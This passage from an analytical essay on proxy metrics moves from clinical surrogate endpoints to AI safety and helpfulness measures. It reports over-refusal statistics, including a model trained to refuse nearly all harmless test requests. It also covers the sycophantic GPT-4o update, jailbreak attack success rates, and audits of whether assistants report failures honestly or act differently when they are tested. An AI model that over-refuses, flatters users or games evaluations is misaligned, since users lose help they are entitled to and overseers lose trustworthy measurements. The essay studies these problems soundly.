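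Failing and Gregory describe the results as frustrated professionals, a confused public, and conservation that almost certainly falls short of what either scientists or the public would prefer. To find this kind of error, someone has to ask why each indicator is on the list and what the agency would give up to improve it. No explosion or count of deaths reveals the error, and more accurate data on beetles would not help, because the beetle scores were correct.

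### Prentice's criterion

Medical statisticians have to decide when a trial can measure something other than what patients care about, so they have a more general version of the condition that made the harvest rate a fair guide to hunters' satisfaction. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) contrasts direct measures of how patients feel, function and survive with indirect ones such as laboratory tests. A surrogate endpoint is an indirect measure that replaces a direct one, so it is a proxy.

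In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice defined a good surrogate as one for which testing whether a treatment has no effect on the surrogate is equivalent to testing whether it has no effect on the true outcome (quoted in Molenberghs, 2022, *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*). To check this, statisticians ask whether the treatment affects the outcome, whether it affects the surrogate, and whether the surrogate is related to the outcome. The last and most demanding test, often called Prentice's criterion, is that once the surrogate's level is known, knowing the treatment must add no information about the outcome.

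Let x be the outcome, y the proxy and a the option that someone chooses. (The letters x and y had the opposite roles in the previous section.) The criterion is

p(x | y, a) = p(x | y).

If it holds, the probability of an outcome under option a is

p(x | a) = Σ p(x | y) p(y | a),

summed over the levels of the proxy. The decision maker can learn p(x | y) once, from old data, and for each new option only has to measure what it does to the proxy. If the criterion fails, the decision maker needs p(x | y, a), which means observing the outcome under every option. Avoiding that work was the reason for using a proxy in the first place.

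The criterion failed for the heart drugs, because a patient whose extra beats had stopped was in more danger if a drug had stopped them. At Texas City, the same injury rate could accompany a low or a high risk of explosion, depending on whether BP maintained the pipes. In England, a recorded time of just under eight minutes could mean that the ambulance had arrived by then or that someone had altered the record. We can't use the criterion in the forestry case, because nobody can write down p(x | y) before deciding what x is.

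It also applies to the formula at the end of the previous section, which used one set of probabilities to turn an option's scores into consequences. This is valid only if the scores mean the same thing for every option. If two assistants have the same harmful compliance rate but one fails mostly on requests for insults and the other on requests about weapons, the developer needs to estimate the probabilities separately for each assistant.

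### The surrogate paradox

A proxy can mislead even when the treatment improves it and better levels of it go with better outcomes. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* calls this problem the surrogate paradox and credits the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who analyzed it in 2013. In an invented trial, 1,000 patients get a drug and 1,000 do not.

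| | Quiet heart rhythm | Irregular rhythm | All patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No drug | 2 of 200 die (1%) | 32 of 800 die (4%) | 34 of 1,000 die |
| Drug | 48 of 800 die (6%) | 20 of 200 die (10%) | 68 of 1,000 die |

A drug raises the share of patients with a quiet heart rhythm from 20% to 80%. With or without the drug, patients with a quiet rhythm are less likely to die than the others, yet the drug doubles the number of deaths.

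An analyst who had only the first row and the new share of quiet rhythms would expect 16 deaths (1% of 800 patients plus 4% of 200), fewer than half as many as without the drug. The calculation assumes that patients with quiet rhythms are equally likely to die with or without the drug, but the first column shows that 6% die with it and 1% without it.

The simplest explanation is that the drug harms the heart in a way that doesn't affect the rhythm. Another possibility is that scars on the heart cause both the extra beats and the deaths, and the beats themselves don't kill anyone. In that case, a quiet rhythm is a good sign in untreated patients because it usually means there is little scarring. A drug that stops the extra beats would leave the scars in place, so it would save nobody, and even a mild side effect would make it harmful on balance.

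A common cause like this can also make the criterion hard to check. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that comparing patients who happen to have the same level of the surrogate is different from setting that level by experiment. In one trial, a drug's direct harm and the distortion from the common cause could cancel out. The criterion would then appear to hold, and the next drug judged by that surrogate might kill people. A trial with too few patients can also miss a remaining effect of the treatment.

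Even a proxy that meets the criterion exactly can mislead someone who looks only at its average. Suppose people go blind if and only if their score on an eye measurement falls below 20, whatever treatment they had. Without treatment, 90 people score 60 and ten score 30, so the average is 57 and nobody goes blind. A treatment raises the 90 people to 70 and lowers the other ten to 10. The average rises to 64, but ten people go blind. To predict this, one needs to know only how many people score below 20, which the average doesn't show.

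### Validated surrogates and the cost of waiting

These cases don't show that people should always wait for the final outcome. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, describe the cost of large trials as a powerful incentive to find designs with fewer patients and shorter follow-up. Delay also harms patients who could benefit from a good treatment but don't get it while the trial is running. *Criteria for Validation of Surrogate Endpoints* notes that investigators can't always follow patients long enough to observe survival, and gives the return of disease after surgery for early cancer as one possible substitute.

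A proxy worked well in colon cancer trials. Patients often have chemotherapy after surgery, and trials traditionally compared how many were still alive after five years. In 2005, Daniel Sargent and colleagues pooled data from 18 randomized trials with 20,898 patients. They found that a treatment's effect on the share of patients alive without a recurrence after three years was a good predictor of its effect on five-year survival. Most recurrences happen within three years, so a trial that uses the earlier measure can report about two years sooner.

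This evidence is much stronger than what doctors had for extra heartbeats. That evidence came from comparing patients, and showed that those with more extra beats died more often. Sargent and colleagues compared treatments, and found that those which did more to prevent recurrence also tended to do more to prevent death. The result may not carry over to a drug that works differently from the ones in those trials. It can also go out of date if doctors get better at treating recurrences, because patients will then live longer after one and the three-year figure will predict five-year survival less well.

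Whether to act on a proxy therefore depends on how likely it is to be right and on the consequences either way. Suppose a new drug improves a surrogate and the final results are two years away. If the surrogate is right, the drug will save 1,000 lives a year, and if it is wrong, the drug will cause 2,000 deaths a year. If q is the probability that the surrogate is right, approving the drug now saves an average of 2,000q − 4,000(1 − q) lives over the two years, which is positive when q is above two-thirds. At 90% the expected gain is 1,400 lives, and at 60% the expected loss is 400. The calculation assumes that someone keeps counting deaths after approval and withdraws the drug if it turns out to be harmful. Otherwise, a harmful drug would keep causing deaths after the two years.

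## What AI safety and helpfulness metrics measure

Developers judge an AI assistant's safety and helpfulness mainly by harmful compliance rates, over-refusal rates, capability benchmarks, human preference ratings and behavioral audits. If the objective is to keep people from harm and give them the help they need, all five are proxies, though some are much closer to it than others.

### The five measures and their objectives

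Testers measuring harmful compliance often use jailbreaks, which alter a request to get past an assistant's safety training. They then call the rate of harmful compliance the attack success rate. Another AI model usually judges the answers because there are too many for people to read. The objective is for fewer people to be harmed, but some people who would act on an unsafe answer could have found the same instructions elsewhere.

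Two common tests of over-refusal are XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests that look alarming, and OR-Bench, which uses software to generate many more. Over-refusal is a proxy for whether people get the help they need. This proxy is closer to its objective, since a person who gets a refusal has already gone without the assistant's help. The tests don't measure how much the person needed that help or whether they found it by rephrasing or looking elsewhere.

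Capability benchmarks consist of tasks that testers can score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The objective is for people to get useful work done. A test like this is fairly close to that objective for someone who wants an assistant to fill in online forms, but it is a poor guide for someone who wants advice about a dispute with a landlord.

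For preference ratings, people see two answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better. A formula borrowed from chess can turn these choices into points for each assistant. If assistant A has d more points than assistant B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A's answer is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so raters should prefer A's answer about 64% of the time if A leads by 100 points. The ratings measure which answers people like, but the objective is for people to get answers that are good for them.

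In a behavioral audit, testers put the assistant in a simulated situation and watch what it does. They might give it a made-up company's email account and see whether it reports honestly on a task it failed to finish. A person or another model then grades the transcript for traits such as honesty, ideally on a scale with a description of each level. The objective is again to keep people from harm, including harm from actions nobody asked the assistant to take. The grade is a constructed attribute of behavior in the simulation and a proxy for behavior in real use, which may differ if the assistant can tell it is being tested.

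All of these classifications depend on the objective. If a company only wants to avoid publishing weapon instructions under its own name, the harmful compliance rate measures that objective almost directly. If the company also cares about what happens to people afterwards, the rate is only a distant proxy for that.

The table applies Keeney and Gregory's five properties to each measure.

| Measure | Kind | Unambiguous | Comprehensive | Direct | Operational | Understandable |
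| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful compliance rate | Proxy, natural unit | No: testers define it differently | No: known requests and attacks only | No: several steps from injury | Yes | Partly: depends on the test set |
| Over-refusal rate | Proxy, natural unit | Partly: half-answers are hard to class | No: alarming-looking requests only | Partly: a step or two from unmet need | Yes | Partly: depends on the test set |
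| Capability benchmark | Proxy, natural unit | Mostly: testers can check answers | No: omits work that is hard to mark | Partly: depends on the user's work | Yes | Yes for one test, less so for an index |
| Preference rating | Proxy, constructed scale | Partly: raters apply their own standards | No: omits everyone but the rater | Partly: liking, not benefit | Yes, but slow | Partly: points need converting to odds |
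| Behavioral audit | Proxy, constructed scale | Partly: depends on the descriptions | Partly: situations that testers imagined | Partly: simulated behavior | Yes, but costly | Yes, if levels have descriptions |

The measures do best on being operational, which is probably why developers use them. They do worst on being comprehensive.

Preference ratings have misled a developer before. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that users in small trials had seemed to like the update, and that the company released it even though some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. Ratings also average over people who want different things. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural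 Value Alignment Problem*, objects that training on average preferences obscures legitimate differences between individuals and groups. The average also leaves out how much the choice mattered. If 60% of raters prefer an answer, the score is the same whether the other 40% found it slightly dull or would have been harmed by following it.

### How a low attack success rate can mislead

An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, and researchers have come close to this case in practice. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of protecting Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The established method trains the model to refuse harmful requests despite disturbances to its internal activity. The new method applies the same technique to 66 statements from personality questionnaires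 and teaches the model to disagree with the undesirable ones, such as "I insult people".

The model refused 53% of a hard set of harmless requests from OR-Bench before any of this training, 66% after the new method and 99% after the established one, although the two trained versions had comparable attack success rates. Judged by those rates alone, the two methods would have seemed about equally good. Merzouk and colleagues had also tested general knowledge and arithmetic, but recognized that such tests can't distinguish a safer model from one that has become more reluctant to answer. An over-cautious model still does arithmetic because a sum doesn't look dangerous. Even the new method may not be good enough, since it made the model refuse 13 more of every 100 harmless requests.

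*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a more extreme form. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Although the training requests were all political, the model's average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But its refusal rate on the 250 harmless requests in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The model had apparently learned to refuse anything that looked risky.

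These sources started from the same model, Qwen3-8B, so their results also show how much the over-refusal tests differ. Before extra training, the model refused 53% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench's hard set and 2% of those in the other test. Differences in instructions and in the judge may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the requests, because OR-Bench's hard set deliberately collects ones that models find difficult. The over-refusal rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and rates from different tests aren't directly comparable.

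To convert either figure into a number of people who went without help, the developer needs to know how often real users make such requests. If one real request in 500 resembles those in the hard set and the model refuses 53% of them, about one request in 1,000 gets a needless refusal for this reason. If the share is one in 20, the rate of these refusals is more than one in 40. Neither test provides that share, so the developer would have to get it from usage records.

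Papers define the attack success rate differently. Merzouk and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model gives a harmful answer. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate as the share of malicious inputs that the model fails to refuse. If someone asks how to make a bomb and the assistant replies with a short history of bomb disposal, the attack fails under the first definition but succeeds under the second. A developer who used the second definition could therefore lower the rate without making anyone safer, by replacing harmless answers with refusals.

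The rate also depends heavily on which attacks the testers try. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with an existing defense called R2D and found an attack success rate of 0% against two automated jailbreak methods, but 32.6% on WildJailbreak, a separate collection of disguised harmful requests. A developer who had run only the first two tests would have reported a perfect score. Real attackers are not limited to the tested methods and can keep looking for one that works.

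### Repeated tries and different wordings

An over-refusal rate also doesn't show whether a model refuses the same requests every time. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five rewordings of each of 2,000 harmless requests and looked for cases in which a model refused one wording but answered others with nearly the same meaning. Mistral 7B refused 499 of roughly 10,700 prompts and Qwen3-8B refused 500, so both had over-refusal rates of about 4.7%. By the researchers' measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals (about 204) were severely inconsistent with its answers to similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's (about 2).

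The measure of inconsistency is a rough proxy. It compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model answered, and the score is higher the more differently the model processed them, based on its internal representations of the words and its confidence in each word. Two prompts that differ by a single word might therefore score low even if the model answers one and refuses the other, though most people would call that the clearest inconsistency. The researchers also identified refusals by looking for phrases like "sorry" and "can't", so a reply that apologized and then helped might count as a refusal. It would be simpler to report the share of requests for which the model answered some wordings and refused others.

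Inconsistent refusals can help a person with a harmless request, because rephrasing will often get an answer, but they can also help someone with a harmful one. Setting B in the earlier example has a harmful compliance rate of 2% in the developer's table, and that figure is compatible with two different patterns of refusal. If every attempt at a harmful request has an independent 2% chance of getting an unsafe answer, someone who tries ten times has an 18% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If the assistant always answers the same 2% of harmful requests and always refuses the rest, retrying a refused request achieves nothing.

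Consistency matters for helpfulness too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and a whole family of questions, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

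Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of answering each of four questions correctly will get all four right only 89% of the time. But a person who wants to hand over a routine task needs it done right every time, so the lower figure is closer to what they care about. That figure also separates the best models more clearly than single-try scores do.

The questions are not a fair sample of everyday use. Each starting question had to produce at least one absurd-looking error in four tries by at least one of five models from earlier in 2026. A user who mostly asks for help with letters shouldn't expect the assistant to be unreliable one time in seven. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who never uploads a picture would see far fewer errors.

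### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of it in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and none of the six models met it on any task. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

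The faults the graders found are hard to catch with questions that have a known answer. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and did poorly at picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An employer would soon notice these faults, but a benchmark that scores only the final answer does not measure whether a model chose a good question to work on.

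*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of an earlier round in October, gives several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than on real work. Benchmarks mostly include tasks that are easy to grade, and their makers often design them to compare new models with older ones instead of with people. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra also averaged 65%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is higher on the index but did no better on Epoch's tasks.

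The hand-graded result is closer to what an employer cares about, but it is based on much less data. The October round had 11 tasks, so one task could change a model's average by up to nine points, and two could account for a gap of 17. All the tasks came from one organization that does research and writes about it. Tasks from a hospital or a law firm might reverse the ranking of the two models.

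Another problem with an index is that its builder has to decide how much each benchmark counts. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 points to 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks. A company that wants an assistant for programmers would choose wrongly if it went by the overall score. The forest plans had the same problem, since merging two indicators changed the winner.

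Benchmarks can also fail to measure what their names suggest, which researchers call a lack of construct validity. A test of "reasoning", for example, might mostly measure whether a model has seen similar puzzles before. In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models, so for most of them readers could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance. Many were meant to measure concepts with no agreed definition, such as harmlessness. Developers can't judge whether a test measures harmlessness directly without knowing what its makers meant by the word.

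Epoch has begun to review individual benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in one batch of eight, Epoch verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. The sample is small, and Epoch may not have chosen it at random. Still, a developer who relies on a published benchmark without checking it takes a real risk, and reading a hundred of its questions would be an easy precaution.

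### Training compute, a proxy that drifts

A proxy that is sound at first can become misleading as circumstances change. Regulators need to decide which AI models are capable enough to require special safety measures, preferably before a developer has finished building them. Many have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for capability. Compute has a natural unit, and a developer can estimate it in advance. For years it was also a reasonable guide, because the most capable models were generally those trained with the most compute.

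The relationship between training compute and capability has weakened. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that better training methods had contributed more than extra compute to recent gains. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Anthropic had earlier supported as a starting point for regulation in California, can therefore miss some highly capable models. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

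Lowering a compute threshold helps only for a while if training methods keep becoming more efficient. Let C be training compute and A the efficiency of the training method, and suppose capability depends on C × A. If A triples every year (an assumption, since the true rate is hard to measure), then after two years a developer can match an old model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ roughly makes up for those two years, but further efficiency gains then let developers reach the same capability with less compute than the new threshold. By Prentice's criterion, compute fails as a surrogate for capability because a model's training year adds information about its capability even when the compute is known.

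The drift matters for international agreements as well as individual laws. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for proposed agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters. But Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and the disclosure covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more.

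Pretraining loss, one suggested replacement, has a similar weakness. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies use it along with other measurements to set common limits. Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool, but it doesn't account for the second stage of training, in which developers reward the model for solving problems and following instructions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, gives the figures that Kaplan used. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first.

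Kaplan recommends also tracking what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures are closer to the danger the limits are meant to prevent, but they are less operational because a developer can only test a model's final abilities after building it.

### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

Developers can sometimes replace a proxy with a better attribute. Until 2025, OpenAI largely trained its models to decide whether a request was harmful and then either comply fully or refuse. This works badly for requests that could have a good or a bad purpose. Someone who asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous may be a worried parent or may be thinking of hurting themselves. Any label the developer gives the request will be wrong for some of the people who send it.

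*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. A grader gives each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is the product s × h. Here is how it might work for the painkiller question, with invented scores.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
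| Refuses without explanation | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Gives a lethal dose and how to take it | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.00 |
| Gives the safe daily limit, the warning signs of an overdose and a poison helpline | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The third answer helps the worried parent and gives little to someone who wants to do harm. A test that counted refusals would either penalize it or treat it the same as the second answer, depending on how the testers labelled the request. Yuan and colleagues found that the method made models both safer and more helpful, particularly on requests with two possible purposes, and that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe.

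The new score is more direct than a count of refusals because it measures what the user receives, but it is still a proxy for what happens to the parent or the person in danger. It also depends on graders, who need clear descriptions of what a safety score of 0.9 means. Multiplying the scores involves a value judgment, because an answer with 0.5 for safety and 1.0 for helpfulness gets the same reward as one with 1.0 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness. Many people would accept that for a question about household cleaning but not for one about nerve gas, unless the graders gave every seriously dangerous answer a safety score close to zero.

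López-Ávila and colleagues improved the measure in another way, by testing pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, such as a request for election propaganda and a factual question about the same election. Because the topics match, a model can't score well on both kinds of request by refusing everything that mentions politics. Adding such pairs to the training data cut refusals of the harmless requests from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. With 1,539 requests of each kind, the model refused 443 fewer harmless requests and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones.

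The pairs also require the developer to specify where the boundary should be. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may need different boundaries within the same topic. A general-purpose judge can't supply these. For example, the elections category in LlamaGuard-3, a widely used judge, covers only false information about how elections work, so it excludes targeted manipulation based on true statements.

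### Can anyone measure an objective that nobody can write down?

LaCroix argues that such improvements can't solve the basic problem, because nobody can benchmark how well a complex AI system serves people's true objectives. A benchmark requires a formal statement of what it is supposed to measure. But AI systems depart from what people want largely because people can't state their objectives completely, and so train the systems on proxies. If people could reliably measure the gap between a proxy and the true objective, they could use that measure to design a better proxy. Because they can't, LaCroix considers attempts to benchmark alignment circular, and concludes that for sufficiently complex objectives it is impossible even in principle to measure how misaligned a system is.

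People can measure a quality without formally defining it. Epoch's staff have no formal definition of good research, but they can read a report and judge whether they would accept it from a colleague. When they did this, they found a 17-point difference between two models with nearly equal scores on their index. Keeney and Gregory's constructed scales work the same way, because people can describe and recognize levels of something they couldn't define in a formula.

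Being able to measure the gap also doesn't guarantee being able to close it. A measure may be good enough for checking a system but too slow or expensive for training it. The investigators in the heart drug trial could check the drugs by counting deaths, but doctors could not use deaths to choose a drug for a particular patient. Similarly, people can carefully grade a few hundred answers, but training may require millions of grades. Some failures are also obvious without a precise objective. Hardly anyone would want an assistant that refuses 99% of the harmless requests in a test, whatever else they disagree about.

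LaCroix's argument against a single score for alignment is stronger. People want conflicting things from the same assistant, and a number that combines them has to favor some people's wishes over others'. Careful grading also can't reveal harms that nobody thought to look for. LaCroix proposes asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this. Decision analysts would recognize these as questions to settle before choosing a measure. The developer with settings A, B and C could start by running each one with a few hundred volunteers, reading the refusals, and asking those refused what they did next.

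## Reading a tradeoff curve drawn from proxies

A developer who has scored several assistants can plot their harmful compliance rates against their over-refusal rates and read the frontier as the list of compromises worth considering. These rates are proxies for harm and help, which are what people care about, and a chart of harm and help could look quite different. An assistant that scores worse on both tests can be better on both objectives. The chart can also leave out an objective, and a tradeoff can appear or vanish depending on which tests and models the developer plots.

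### Better scores, worse results

Suppose model X has a harmful compliance rate of 1% and an over-refusal rate of 2%, while model Y has rates of 3% and 4%. Each model receives 1,000 harmful requests and 20,000 borderline harmless ones. X's unsafe answers are mostly about poisons and Y's are mostly insults, so the developer judges X's to be ten times as severe. X tends to refuse people who ask about overdoses or violent partners, whereas Y refuses people who ask how to shoot a portrait. The developer judges a wrong refusal by X to be five times as harmful as one by Y.

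| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe answers | 10 | 30 |
| Severity of each | 10 | 1 |
| Total harm | 100 | 30 |
| Wrong refusals | 400 | 800 |
| Cost of each | 5 | 1 |
| Total lost help | 2,000 | 800 |

X dominates Y on the scores even though Y dominates X on the objectives. Adjusting the weights can't fix this. With w again as the exchange rate between the two scores, the totals are w + 2 for X and 3w + 4 for Y, so X has the lower total and wins for every positive w. A developer who followed the normally sound advice to discard dominated options first would drop Y before anyone had discussed values. The scores fail Prentice's criterion here because knowing which model gave an unsafe answer helps predict how bad the answer is.

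If h is a model's harmful compliance rate and s is the average severity of its unsafe answers, X does less harm than Y only when s(X)/s(Y) is below h(Y)/h(X). That limit is 3 in this example, and the one for refusals is 2. If X's harmful compliance rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, its unsafe answers would have to be more than 30 times as severe as Y's to reverse the order. A ranking based on a score is therefore fairly reliable when the lead is big, but not when it is narrow.

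Only one of the two orders needs to reverse. If each of X's unsafe answers were ten times as severe as one of Y's, but each of its wrong refusals lost as much help as one of Y's, X would cause more harm (100 against 30) and lose less help (400 against 800). Neither model would dominate the other, so Y would belong on the frontier.

The developer can check for this with little effort. The two models gave 40 unsafe answers between them, which one person could read in an afternoon, and a sample of 100 refusals from each model would give a rough idea of how much harm the refusals do. Ten unsafe answers from X are too few to estimate their average severity well, because a single disastrous answer could change the average substantially. Reading them is still much better than assuming that all unsafe answers are equally severe.

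### An audit of 21 models

If safety always came at the expense of helpfulness, models with low harmful compliance would tend to have high over-refusal. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) looked for this pattern in 21 open-weight models, using four collections of prompts. OR-Bench has 80,359 harmless requests and 655 toxic ones, and XSTest has 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones. ToxiGen has about 251,000 prompts about demographic groups, half of them toxic. BOLD has 7,201 harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia.

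The models produced more than 7.1 million responses. Llama-3.3-70B, the main judge, labelled each one as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer, and Qwen-2.5-32B labelled them all a second time. Only unsafe answers to toxic prompts count as harmful compliance, so a model can do well on those prompts without refusing. The OR-Bench results here use the main judge's labels.

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
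| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.13% | 15.69% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.32% | 0.00% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.38% | 1.76% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.85% | 4.30% |
| Silma-9B | 2.51% | 15.35% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91% | 0.33% |
| Jais-7B | 3.07% | 14.86% |
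| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.62% | 8.95% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 5.63% | 13.46% |
| Rakuten-7B | 7.58% | 2.34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.88% | 0.00% |
| Bllossom-8B | 7.96% | 0.90% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The table lists 22 models, but the published correlation matches the data for only 21 of them, excluding Llama-3.3-70B, the main judge. Lower is better for both rates, so a tradeoff would appear as a negative correlation. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (r = −0.032, p = 0.89). They call this their most fundamental result and conclude that a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts carries essentially no information about how it handles harmful ones.

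That conclusion of independence is too strong. Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still answered many toxic ones unsafely, and without it the correlation is about −0.40. There is no good reason to exclude Airavata, but a finding of independence shouldn't depend on one model. Even with Airavata included, the results for 21 models are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41. The audit does show that heavy refusal doesn't guarantee safety and that a model can score well on both tests.

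Only Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B are on the frontier. Moving from Qwen to Mistral reduces over-refusal by 0.13 points and increases harmful compliance by 13.79 points, so Mistral is the better choice only if w is below about 0.01. A company that had to pick one of these models, and trusted these two columns, would hardly face a tradeoff. It shouldn't trust them completely, though, because zero unsafe answers to 655 requests is compatible with a true rate of almost 0.5% on similar requests, and a determined attacker would send more cunning ones.

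The choice of benchmark can also reverse dominance. On OR-Bench, Falcon3-7B beats Llama-3-8B on both rates. On XSTest, neither model gave an unsafe answer, but Falcon refused 8.89% of the harmless requests and Llama 4.22%, so Llama dominates Falcon. The margins are thin (Falcon's lead in harmful compliance on OR-Bench comes from about two answers), but a developer who ran only one test would not have known that the other reversed the ranking.

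### How far the results depend on the judge

Across models and benchmarks, the correlation between the two judges' over-refusal rates was 0.990, but the correlation between their harmful compliance rates was only 0.356. On ToxiGen, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other put it at 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about answers that gave indirect help or opened with a warning, because people have no agreed definition of harmful compliance.

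One of the researchers also checked 50 XSTest cases described as disagreements between the judges, and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. These can't all have been disagreements, because the researcher could agree with at most one judge in each, and the two counts add up to 88. The paper also reports elsewhere that the judges agreed perfectly on XSTest, so the check is weak support for preferring the Llama judge.

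Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found in *SSP-Bench* that judges can rank models in nearly the same order while disagreeing about what share of their answers are safe. They generated new harmful prompts, partly from a database of real incidents involving AI, and had two judges label the answers. The rank correlation between the judges was 0.968, but one rated 26% of Llama-3.3-70B's answers safe and the other rated 86% safe. The more lenient judge's policy has no category for several of the harms in the test, such as manipulation and harassment.

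The judges' agreement on the order is enough to decide which model is safer, but not how much over-refusal the extra safety is worth. In the same tests, GPT-5 refused 7.2% of harmless borderline questions and Gemini 3 refused none. GPT-5 was 44 points safer by the stricter judge's scores, which is about 0.16 points of over-refusal for each point of safety. By the lenient judge's scores, it was less than 5 points safer, which is about 1.5 points of over-refusal for each point of safety. A developer with w equal to 1 would therefore choose GPT-5 using the stricter judge's scores and Gemini 3 using the lenient judge's.

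### Tests that reveal or hide a tradeoff

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found a strong tradeoff across 32 models on the benchmark of the same name. The rank correlation between refusing toxic requests and refusing safe ones was 0.89. Deniz and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.84, between safety and over-refusal on their new prompts. In both cases a positive correlation means a tradeoff, because refusing toxic requests is good and refusing safe ones is bad.

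Part of the difference from the audit comes from the models, since both studies included commercial ones. Another part probably comes from the requests. Cui and colleagues used only the hard set of about 1,000 requests, while Al Hasan and Biswas used the full set of about 80,000. Most models rarely refuse anything in the full set, so a cautious model stands out less. Cui and colleagues also counted refusals on both axes, so a general tendency to refuse raises both figures.

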